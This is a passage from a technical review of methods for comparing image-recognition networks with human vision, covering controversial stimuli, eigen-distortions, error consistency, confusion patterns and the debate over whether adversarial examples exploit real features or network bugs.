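| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Capsule network, usual answer | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
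| Small feedforward network | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

On ordinary digits, all the models except the two generative ones had correlations between 0.89 and 0.92, so an experimenter could have learned very little from comparing them. On the controversial images, the models' correlations differed widely and much of their ranking was reversed.

A possible reason is visible in the images. When both models were standard discriminative networks, the image usually looked meaningless to people, much like a fooling image, and they rated both target digits low, which counted against both networks. When one of the models was generative or relied on redrawing, people nearly always saw a digit, and it was the one that this model had detected. For ABS to detect a 7, the search has to produce an image that ABS's own network for 7s could have generated.

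The two versions of the capsule network make an especially clean comparison because they use the same trained weights. Taking the network's answer from its redrawing of the image raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.44 to 0.57 and hardly affected ordinary digits. Golan and colleagues also checked whether ABS did well only because it has a separate network for each digit, but using ten separate feedforward networks, one per digit, did not improve the images. Using features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs didn't improve them either. A network also trained on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs still detected digits in images that people couldn't read.

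The overall ranking depends on the mix of images, though. Controversial images made up 88% of the set, and in simulations with other proportions, ABS beat the discriminative models only when the great majority of images were controversial. On ordinary digits, its correlation was lower than any discriminative model's. ABS misclassified only 1% of MNIST's test digits, so the weak correlation presumably comes mostly from its confidence levels.

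### How well could any model do?

Even a perfect model of human vision would not reach a correlation of 1, because people differ from one another and give inconsistent answers. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could achieve despite this variation. Golan and colleagues estimated it from both sides:

- **Lower bound:** Leave out one person, average everyone else's ratings, and correlate this average with the ratings of the person left out. Repeat for each person and take the mean. A perfect model should do at least this well, because the average of 29 people still contains some of their individual noise.
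- **Upper bound:** Search for the single set of 8,200 predictions with the highest average correlation with all 30 people. This search uses the very ratings it has to predict, so no real model can do better.

For example, suppose that half the variation in each person's ratings is shared by everyone and the other half is individual noise. A perfect model would predict only the shared half, so its correlation with each person's ratings would be √0.5, or about 0.71. With 30 people, the ceiling's lower and upper bounds would be about 0.70 and 0.72. A score of 0.70 would therefore be almost perfect, but it would be poor if the ceiling were 0.95.

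All nine digit models, including ABS, fell significantly short of the ceiling's lower bound. Golan and colleagues show the ceiling only in charts, but they report that the gap between it and the models widened as they increased the share of controversial images. People agreed with one another about these images in ways that none of the models predicted.

### Seven models of small photographs

Handwritten digits are an unusual test because people produce them with a pen and they are far simpler than objects. The second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs. ABS doesn't work well on such pictures, so Golan and colleagues included a hybrid, the joint energy model. It is trained both to label photographs, as a discriminative network is, and to assign real photographs a high likelihood. Before classifying an image, it adjusts the image in 20 small steps towards one to which it assigns a higher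 likelihood.

The researchers made 420 controversial images from the 21 possible pairs of seven models and added 60 ordinary photographs. Thirty people rated these images, and another 30 rated a new set made in the same way. The results were almost identical, and the table combines both groups.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Controversial images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy model (hybrid) | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
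| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Network with feedback between layers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Comparison with stored photographs (generative) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The hybrid did best overall, with a correlation of 0.43, which means it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings. Every model again fell short of the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

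Wide-ResNet has the same design as the hybrid but only the usual training. The difference between them on controversial images, 0.35 against 0.16, therefore comes from the hybrid's training, its 20 adjustment steps, or both, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks on these images. Its overall advantage over them came mainly from ordinary photographs.

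The generative model that compared pixels with stored photographs came last, so being generative wasn't enough by itself. Golan and colleagues interpret the success of the two winning models as a hint that human recognition also includes some generative inference, though the best-predicting model may still work differently from people.

The instructions could have influenced the ratings. In pilot tests, a few participants gave zero to every image that wasn't a photograph. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to rate anything that reminded them of an object at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for spotting objects that were hard to recognise. This gave participants who saw nothing a reason to guess, so low ratings may reflect a search for hints rather than recognition. A model that correctly detected no object would score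 lower as a result.

### Larger sets of models and categories

Ten models of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would form 45 pairs, each with 999,000 combinations of target categories, or about 45 million images, so Golan and colleagues propose computing only a sample. They also suggest testing several trained copies of each network, because a single copy, like a single person, may have quirks that others lack.

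On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks came second to the hybrid. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* set ImageNet networks of this kind against one another and found that they agreed with people only at chance level. The two results are compatible because most of the CIFAR-10 images that targeted an adversarially trained network set it against another kind of network, and many of those other networks detected objects in patterns that meant nothing to people. An adversarially trained network loses this advantage when all the others are adversarially trained too, and the images then test the remaining differences between them.

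### Predicting which changes people notice

Models can also disagree about how visible a change to an image is, even if the object stays the same. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) compute the changes that a model predicts people will find easiest and hardest to see, then measure how large each must be before people notice it.

Let f(x) be the model's activations for a picture x. A small change of size α in direction u, where u has length 1, changes the activations by approximately αJu. J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each activation changes with each pixel value. The size of the change in the activations is

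α√(uᵀMu), where M = JᵀJ

The small T means that rows and columns swap places. If the activations have random noise of equal size in every unit, M is also the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how well an ideal observer could detect small changes. The eigenvectors of M are the directions that M stretches without turning, and each one's eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretch. Along an eigenvector, the change in activations is α√λ. If people notice a change when it exceeds some fixed amount β, the detection threshold is

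T = β/√λ

The eigenvector with the largest λ is therefore the most noticeable change, and the one with the smallest λ is the least noticeable. These two are the model's eigen-distortions.

A picture with two pixels shows how this works. Suppose one unit responds to 4 times the sum of the pixel values, and another to their difference. Then

J = [4, 4; 1, −1] and M = [17, 15; 15, 17]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The direction (1, 1), in which both pixels get brighter together, has an eigenvalue of 32. The direction (1, −1), in which one gets brighter and the other darker, has an eigenvalue of 2. The model predicts that people need √(32/2) = 4 times as much of the second change to notice it.

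For a picture with 150,528 values, M would have about 23 billion entries, too many to handle directly. But a computer can multiply M by an image without storing M. Berardino and colleagues start with random noise, multiply it by M, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (17, 15) and then (514, 510), which is very close to the direction (1, 1). To find the least noticeable change, they subtract the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of M and run the same procedure again.

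When MAD holds the MSE fixed and the changes are small, the best and worst images according to the other model are its two eigen-distortions. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (2017) calls this "analytic MAD" and points out that a gradient search takes much more computation and may get stuck.

### What people noticed

Berardino and colleagues computed eigen-distortions for six photographs. On each trial, people saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and said which looked more distorted. The threshold was the size at which they were right 75% of the time. A model's score was

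D = average of ln(threshold for the least noticeable change / threshold for the most noticeable change)

If people need 20 times as much of one change as of the other to notice it, D is about 3. A model that treats every direction alike, as MSE does, should score about 0. A higher D is better because the model has found one change that people see easily and another that they hardly see. The model doesn't have to predict the ratio correctly, so it can score well even if it exaggerates the difference.

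Ten people viewed changes computed from six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. Its early layers predicted people's thresholds better than its later ones. The "most noticeable" changes computed from later layers were easier for people to see, but so, in general, were the "least noticeable" ones. The later layers barely responded to some changes that people saw well, a local form of the excess invariance that metamers reveal. This is partly unavoidable in the deepest layer, which has fewer activations than the picture has pixels. Some directions must therefore have λ = 0, for which the predicted threshold is infinite.

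A second experiment, with 19 people, compared models that had all learned to predict ratings of picture quality:

| Model | Fitted numbers | Correlation with quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional network | 436,908 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 with reweighted layers | 13 weights | 0.84 |
| Full model of early vision | 12 | 0.82 |

By the usual measure, the three models are almost equally good. But on eigen-distortions, the model of early vision did substantially better than the other two, and better than any single layer of the original VGG16. The early-vision model imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station between the eye and the cortex. Its main feature is gain control, which divides each response by the local brightness and then by the local contrast. A change therefore affects the model's output less in a busy part of the picture, just as people find speckle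 harder to see in grass than in a clear sky.

A reduced model that adjusted only for local brightness had a correlation of just 0.74 with quality ratings, but it still beat the convolutional network on eigen-distortions. Choosing the model with the better ratings score would have meant choosing the worse predictor of what people can see. But the experiment used only six photographs and compared particular networks, so it doesn't rule out that another convolutional network could learn the same thing.

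### Two distortions for many models

Each pair of eigen-distortions comes from a single model, so two models that differ in other ways can produce nearly the same pair. To address this, Zhou and colleagues (2023) chose image changes that maximize or minimize the ratio of two models' sensitivities. Comparing four models this way would require 12 changes for each photograph, two for each of the six pairs of models.

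Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, choose just two changes, u and v, however many models there are. Each model n has a sensitivity dₙ(u) = √(uᵀMₙu), as before, and the search finds the u and v that maximise

variance across models of ln(dₙ(u) / dₙ(v))

Using a ratio means that multiplying all of a model's activations by 10 has no effect. Suppose three models have these sensitivities:

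| Model | To u | To v | ln(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 2.08 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 8 | −2.08 |

Model A predicts that v has to be eight times as large as u to be equally visible, and model C predicts that u has to be eight times as large as v. If people's threshold for v were twice their threshold for u, the natural log of their ratio would be ln 2, or 0.69, which is closest to model B's value. Two random changes would be a poor test, because all the models might give ratios close to 1.

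The researchers applied this to the full model of early vision and its three reduced versions. They scaled u and v until a given model was equally sensitive to both, so the two changes should look equally strong if the model is right. Both changes were visible for the full model and the simplest one, but for the other two, one change was obvious and the other invisible. The researchers judged this by eye and did not measure thresholds. The simplest model has no gain control and had done worst of the four in Berardino and colleagues' experiment, yet this comparison showed no fault in it. A single pair is a limited test because two models can both match people's sensitivity to u and v but differ on other changes.

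Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues also compared layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured or high-contrast areas, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth ones. Training on pictures with altered textures didn't change this. When they added adversarially trained versions, the distortions separated the networks by training rather than by architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to a pattern that looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

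Nobody has yet published people's thresholds for principal distortions, so it isn't known which of these networks comes closest to human sensitivity. To find out, experimenters could measure people's thresholds for one pair of distortions, discard the half of the models whose predictions are furthest from those thresholds, and compute a new pair for the rest. With 64 models, this would take about 12 distortions per photograph, compared with 128 if every model needed its own two. However, these predictions are exact only for extremely small changes, and a change that people can just detect may already be too large for the predictions to hold.

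## Measuring agreement across many images

Each measure described so far suits one kind of image: d′ for perturbed images, where it measures whether people can detect the perturbation, mean agreement for fooling images, and correlation with people's ratings for controversial stimuli. Researchers also compare networks and people on large sets of ordinary or distorted pictures that were not designed to mislead either. They then summarise thousands of answers in one number, and two different summaries of the same answers can lead to opposite conclusions about how alike networks and people are.

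### Accuracy as pictures get worse

The simplest way to compare people and networks is to distort photographs step by step and record how the accuracy of each falls. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a laboratory for an influential benchmark of this kind, described in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Much as in the 2018 experiments described earlier, people saw each picture briefly and then chose one of sixteen categories. Twelve of the 17 picture sets use graded distortions such as noise, blur or lower contrast. The other five each use a single kind of change, such as reducing objects to black silhouettes.

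To compare 52 networks with these people, the researchers calculated

A = average of (person's accuracy − network's accuracy)²

over all the people, distortion levels and picture sets. Squaring the difference at each level stops opposite errors from cancelling. Suppose people get 90%, 70% and 50% right at three noise levels, and a network gets 100%, 70% and 40%. Both average 70%, but A is about 0.007 instead of zero, because the network loses accuracy faster.

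Squaring also removes the direction of the gap, so a network that is 10 points better than people at every level gets the same A, 0.01, as one that is 10 points worse. This matters because the gap has partly reversed. In 2018, every tested network was at or near chance on noisy images that people could still recognize. By 2021, the best networks matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, did much better than people overall, though people saw each image only briefly and might have done better with more time.

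### The same score from different mistakes

If a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right, A is zero whether they miss the same 20 pictures or 20 different ones. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to compare answers picture by picture, which requires showing everyone the same pictures. The 2018 experiments hadn't done this, so the 2021 benchmark needed new human data.

The share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong is high whenever both observers are accurate, even if their errors are unrelated. Two observers who are each right on 95% of the pictures agree on 90% of them even if they never miss the same one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. They called the result error consistency.

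If the two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If the observers agree on 80% of the pictures, κ is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. In a set of 100 pictures, they would both be wrong on five, compared with two expected by chance.

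A κ of 0 means the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means both observers miss exactly the same pictures. Negative values mean they tend to miss different ones. In this example κ could have been at most 0.62. It would have reached that value if all ten of the more accurate observer's errors were among the other's 20, so that the two observers agreed on 90 pictures.

Error consistency uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, the picture counts towards agreement. Misclassification agreement is stricter: it measures how often two observers chose the same wrong label on the pictures they both got wrong.

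### The gap in errors, 2020 and 2021

The 2020 study compared people with networks trained on ImageNet. One test used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People had an average κ of 0.331 with one another, but only 0.068 with ResNet-50. Agreement with people was no better for CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual pathway, at 0.066, and was 0.080 for the much older AlexNet. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so the brain-inspired design hardly changed which pictures the network got wrong.

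The 2021 benchmark included networks trained on far more pictures. On twelve of its image sets, including noise, contrast and rotation, networks were often more accurate than people, but the errors of the more accurate networks were no more like people's. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and the shape-texture mixtures), a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly.

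CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, made errors closest to people's overall. Noisy Student was trained on nearly as many pictures and was very accurate, but its error consistency was poor. The number of training pictures therefore can't fully explain CLIP's result. The two networks also differed in their labels and training method.

### When accuracies differ

Some of the gap in errors may come from the formula for κ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that κ cannot be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. If people get 75% of the pictures right and a network gets 99%, κ can be at most 0.06, and only if people also miss every picture the network misses. If the network makes no errors, κ is zero regardless of which pictures people miss. Networks can therefore appear less human-like simply because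 they have become more accurate.

Klein and colleagues also give κ a more concrete meaning. Imagine that a network copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, κ equals c. Otherwise,

κ = c · (1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²) / (1 − p₁p₂ − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

where p₁ is the person's accuracy and p₂ the network's. When people are right on exactly half the pictures, the fraction equals 1 for any network. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the set this way, so that κ can be read as the share of copied results regardless of the network's accuracy.

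This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove the limit. On a balanced set, half of the results a network copied from people would be errors, so a network that is wrong on only 1% of the pictures can have copied at most 2% of people's results, and its κ can't exceed 0.02. The comparison works best when people and networks have similar error rates on the set.

### How many pictures are enough?

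Error consistency depends heavily on a few pictures. In the worked example, a sixth shared error would raise κ from 0.23 to 0.31, and losing one would lower it to 0.15, with both accuracies unchanged. Earlier studies mostly reported κ for individual networks without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping:

1. From the N pictures that both observers answered, draw N at random, allowing repeats.
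2. Calculate κ for this new set.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. They recommend at least 1,000 answers per observer, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%.

In a bootstrap of the 2021 benchmark, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than any network was with them, so the main finding held up. The ranking of the 52 networks was less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the bootstrapped ones. About 94% of pairs therefore kept their order, and most of the doubt concerns networks with similar scores.

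Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how brain-like they are, uses the same human data for part of its score. Klein and colleagues had to estimate its uncertainty intervals because Brain-Score doesn't store networks' individual answers. CLIP came first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

### Where current models stand

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier study. Fifteen were image networks, and 30 were vision-language models that replied in words. The table shows some of the results. The first row gives people's average accuracy and the average κ between pairs of people.

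| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.1% | 0.478 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people, but only four, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, matched or exceeded people's consistency with one another. Newer versions were not always more human-like. Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its errors matched people's much less closely.

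These four results don't mean that the gap in errors has closed. They come from 80 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average. The κ for individual pairs of people also ranged widely, from 0.150 to 0.812. Silhouettes were one of the five sets on which accurate networks already made more human-like errors in 2021, and Athreya and Malladi didn't test noise, contrast or the other distortions where the gap had been wide. The models also had no equivalent of people's 200-millisecond time limit.

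Recent networks may also have been trained on many of the older distortions, since blurred and low-contrast pictures are common on the web. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced distortions meant to be unfamiliar to networks trained on web pictures, and collected 11,400 human answers. The best models were often more accurate than the best human observers, so people no longer reliably do better on unfamiliar distortions. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, which means many networks still fail on different pictures from people.

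### Pictures with no right answer

Accuracy and error consistency both need a correct label, and a picture halfway between a duck and a rabbit doesn't have one. Experimenters can still compare how often each observer answers "rabbit" as the picture changes from one animal into the other.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made such pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns a text prompt into numbers before drawing. They mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportion α, where 0 is all duck and 1 is all rabbit. Five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings for how strictly the generator follows the prompt, and ten random starting points gave 300 pictures. People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each one, and the researchers fitted the curve

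P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − m)))

Here m is the mixture at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely answers. Bias is m − 0.5, so a negative value means a tendency to answer "rabbit". Sensitivity depends on β, the steepness of the curve.

For example, a person might have m = 0.48 and β = 15, and a network m = 0.42 and β = 25. For an even mixture, the person would answer "rabbit" 57% of the time and the network 88%. The network answers "rabbit" more often because it switches to that answer earlier (bias) and more abruptly (sensitivity).

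The eight networks were ImageNet classifiers. To simulate a human participant, Hu and colleagues did the following with each network:

1. Add up its probabilities for the rabbit categories, and do the same for the duck categories.
2. Rescale the two totals so that they add up to 1.
3. For each picture, draw "duck" or "rabbit" at random with these probabilities.
4. Fit the same curve as for people.
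5. Repeat until there are as many simulated participants as human ones.

The classifiers were more biased towards "rabbit" than people were, and most had steeper curves. AlexNet was the main exception, with a much shallower curve than people's when the generator followed the prompt strictly. A second experiment with elephants and rabbits gave broadly similar results, though the classifiers were less biased. CORnet, the brain-inspired design, again wasn't noticeably more human-like.

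The bias is easier to interpret as a difference between people and networks than as a distance from 0.5. The midpoint is halfway between two lists of numbers in the generator's text system, and the picture it produces may not resemble both animals equally.

The rescaling step can also produce strong preferences from almost no evidence. If a network gives 2% to rabbits, 1% to ducks and 97% to teapots, its simulated participant answers "rabbit" two-thirds of the time. Steepness partly reflects confidence and attention, because an overconfident network's simulated answers switch more sharply and tired or inattentive people have flatter curves. Two observers can also have identical curves but disagree about which pictures at a given mixture look like rabbits.

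### Distortions of equal difficulty

Settings for different distortions are hard to compare. A blur setting of 10 and a contrast of 5% may be equally hard for people, or one may be trivial and the other impossible. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose ordering distortions by how much they lower human accuracy before comparing errors.

They convert each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and calculate

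score = (average for distorted pictures − average for clean pictures) / spread for clean pictures

The spread is the standard deviation across people's results. If accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.10. Dividing this change by a spread of 0.5 gives a score of −3.7. A blur and a contrast change with the same score are equally hard for people by this measure.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues applied the score to 65 combinations of distortion and strength from the 2021 benchmark, each with four human participants. They used a statistical grouping method to sort the scores into four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level people were guessing, so their errors agreed very little, and we can learn almost nothing from a network's low error consistency with them.

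The categories people confused also depended more on difficulty than on the type of distortion. This suggests that averaging over all strengths of one distortion, as many comparisons do, mixes quite different patterns of error.

Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like at the two middle levels, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on the remaining designs. According to the abstract, convolutional networks were closer to people than self-attention networks were on the milder distortions and less close on the harder ones, while the introduction states the reverse.

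Distortions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for networks. At a level where people are 75% correct, a network that is 95% correct can reach a κ of at most 0.27, while one that is 50% correct can reach 0.50. The difficulty score makes distortions more comparable, but anyone ranking networks by κ still needs to check their accuracies first.

### Comparing patterns of confusion

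Another way to compare observers is by which categories they confuse and how those confusions change as image quality drops. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) do this in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* with rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to work out how far they can compress a signal before it becomes too inaccurate. "Distortion" here means how serious the observer's errors are on average, not the damage to the picture. The rate is how much information, in bits, the observer's answers carry about the true categories.

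With sixteen equally common categories, perfect answers carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If one answer in four may be wrong and all errors cost the same, the minimum falls to

4 − [0.25 · log₂ 4 + 0.75 · log₂(4/3)] − 0.25 · log₂ 15 ≈ 2.2 bits

If confusing a cat with a dog is a less serious error than confusing a cat with a truck, the observer can use less information by allowing more of the less serious errors. The rate-distortion curve gives the minimum amount of information needed (the rate) for each average severity of error (the distortion).

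Caglar and colleagues obtained a curve for each observer in four steps:

1. Count how often each category receives each answer, which gives a confusion matrix.
2. Infer how costly each error is to that observer, treating frequent confusions as cheap.
3. Calculate the curve from these costs.
4. Record its slope (how much extra information it takes to reduce errors), its curvature (how suddenly that changes) and the area beneath it, a summary of overall efficiency.

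Researchers compared human data from the 2018 and 2021 studies with results from 18 networks under twelve kinds of image distortion. The method described the confusions of both people and networks fairly well, but most families of networks had steeper and more sharply curved results than people did. CLIP's accuracy was not significantly different from people's, but its slope and curvature were both higher. Self-attention networks were the only family whose curvature was indistinguishable from people's.

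In one group, networks trained on distorted pictures moved closer to people's slope and curvature, but their accuracy was lower. Networks trained specifically to withstand one or many kinds of noise became more accurate than people and had a similar slope, but their curvature fell below the human value.

In the networks, the inferred costs also correlated with how different the categories' activations were, which is some evidence that the method detects more than a quirk of the answers. But the method infers a separate set of costs for each observer, so a difference between two curves may come partly from the costs it assigns to errors.

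Confusion matrices also don't record which individual pictures were misclassified. Suppose a person and a network see the same ten pictures of cats, and each mistakes three for dogs, with no picture in common. Their confusion matrices for cats are identical, but κ for those ten pictures is −0.43. Comparing rate-distortion curves therefore can't replace comparing errors on individual pictures.

### Judging which objects belong together

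Naming tasks barely test which objects people see as more alike than others. In the odd-one-out task, an observer sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, without having to label any of them.

A network that produces only activations can also do the task. The experimenter measures the angle between each pair of activation lists to find the most similar pair. If the similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for dog and truck, and 0.2 for cat and truck, the truck is the odd one out. Vision-language models can answer directly with a number.

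Athreya and Malladi gave their 45 models 500 such trios, made from photographs of objects, and counted how often each model made the most common human choice. GPT-5.5 did best with 56%, compared with 50% for CLIP. When people repeat the task, their most common choice stays the same about 86% of the time, so even the best model was about 30 percentage points below that ceiling.

The most common human choice happened to be in the first position in 39% of the trios, so a model could score 39% by always answering "1". This makes the usual chance level of one in three misleading. None of the seven open vision-language models scored above 39%.

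A model's agreement with people on one task was also a poor guide to its agreement on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes but scored only 40% on the trios, barely more than it would have scored by always answering "1". The study also tested models on judging colours and counting groups of coloured dots. The rank correlations between models' scores on the four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so a high score on one task is weak evidence that a model is human-like in general.

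### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who recognises more of the distorted pictures? | Accuracy at each distortion level | Equal scores can hide errors on entirely different pictures |
| Do people and the network fail on the same pictures? | Error consistency (κ) | A large difference in accuracy forces it down, and small sets make it unreliable |
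| Do they make the same wrong choice? | Misclassification agreement | Easy sets leave few shared errors to compare |
| Where does one category turn into another, and how sharply? | Bias and sensitivity | An overconfident network can look more sensitive |
| Are two distortions equally hard for people? | Difficulty score based on human accuracy | The same two distortions may not be equally hard for a network |
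| How do confusions between categories change as errors become more acceptable? | Rate-distortion curve | It pools pictures, and each observer has its own error costs |
| Do they see the same objects as alike? | Odd-one-out agreement | Always choosing one position can beat the nominal chance level |

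## Which image features explain the differences

Error consistency and similar scores record how far networks and people differ, but not why. Researchers have tested four main explanations:

- Networks use patterns that predict the label but that people don't use.
- Networks rely on texture, and people on shape.
- Networks base their answers on different parts of the picture.
- People know how objects of each category can look, while classifiers learn only where one category ends and the next begins.

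A network's design alone doesn't seem to protect it from fooling images, since a vision transformer was no harder to mislead with them than older convolutional networks.

### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns a picture into one number, such as how furry it looks. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

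average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if this stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture:

average of [smallest y · f(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on clean pictures but can stop being useful after a small perturbation. For example, a faint texture might average 0.4 on clean pictures, and a small perturbation might lower that by 0.9, to −0.5, so that the texture points to the wrong category. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network will use this texture as readily as the shape of an ear.

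The rival view is that perturbations exploit accidental flaws in one network's weights, or "bugs". Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment for which the two views predict different results:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and pick another category, say "cat".
3. Perturb the picture slightly until the network answers "cat".
4. Relabel it "cat", although people still see a dog.
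5. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on nothing else.
6. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The second network classified 63.3% of clean pictures correctly when the new labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after ordinary training. If the perturbations had exploited only flaws in the first network, the second would have learned nothing from them about real cats.

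In a stricter version, every category had a fixed replacement label. For example, all dogs were labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would call a clean dog a cat and always be wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

The result also suggests that perturbations transfer between networks because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

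### What the critics found

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators independently reproduced the central experiment. They disagreed more about how to interpret it.

Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of visible features. When labels are random, even a slight trace of a cat's shape is informative, because nothing else that people can see predicts the label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that small perturbations provably could not overturn. The classifier labeled 23.5% of clean pictures correctly after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-label set.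 Visible features therefore explain part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-label set, but there is no sign that they contributed to the 43.7% from the fixed-label set.

The other commentator showed that bugs exist too. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network F while ten others, F₁ to F₁₀, still give the correct answer:

minimise L(F(x + δ), target) + average of L(Fᵢ(x + δ), correct label)

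At a budget of 8 grey levels, these perturbations fooled the network they were made for 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these perturbations, the network trained on the perturbed pictures classified 2.5% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD perturbations.

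Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many perturbations exploit useful features, not that all do, and that fixing bugs would therefore not be enough.

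In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind is. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the answers of four other copies, trained from different starting weights. They compared this change with the typical difference between clean pictures of the two categories. At a budget of 3 grey levels, about 40% of the perturbations produced less than a tenth of that difference. At 8 grey levels, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, only 0.2% did. Most ordinary attacks at the usual budget therefore exploit something the copies share, although copies with the same design and training pictures could also share flaws.

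Crawford and colleagues also found that ordinary perturbations still produced their target label 95% of the time after small random crops, rotations and colour changes. When the perturbations were designed not to transfer, the same changes made the network return to the original label 86% of the time.

### Are these patterns features that people could use?

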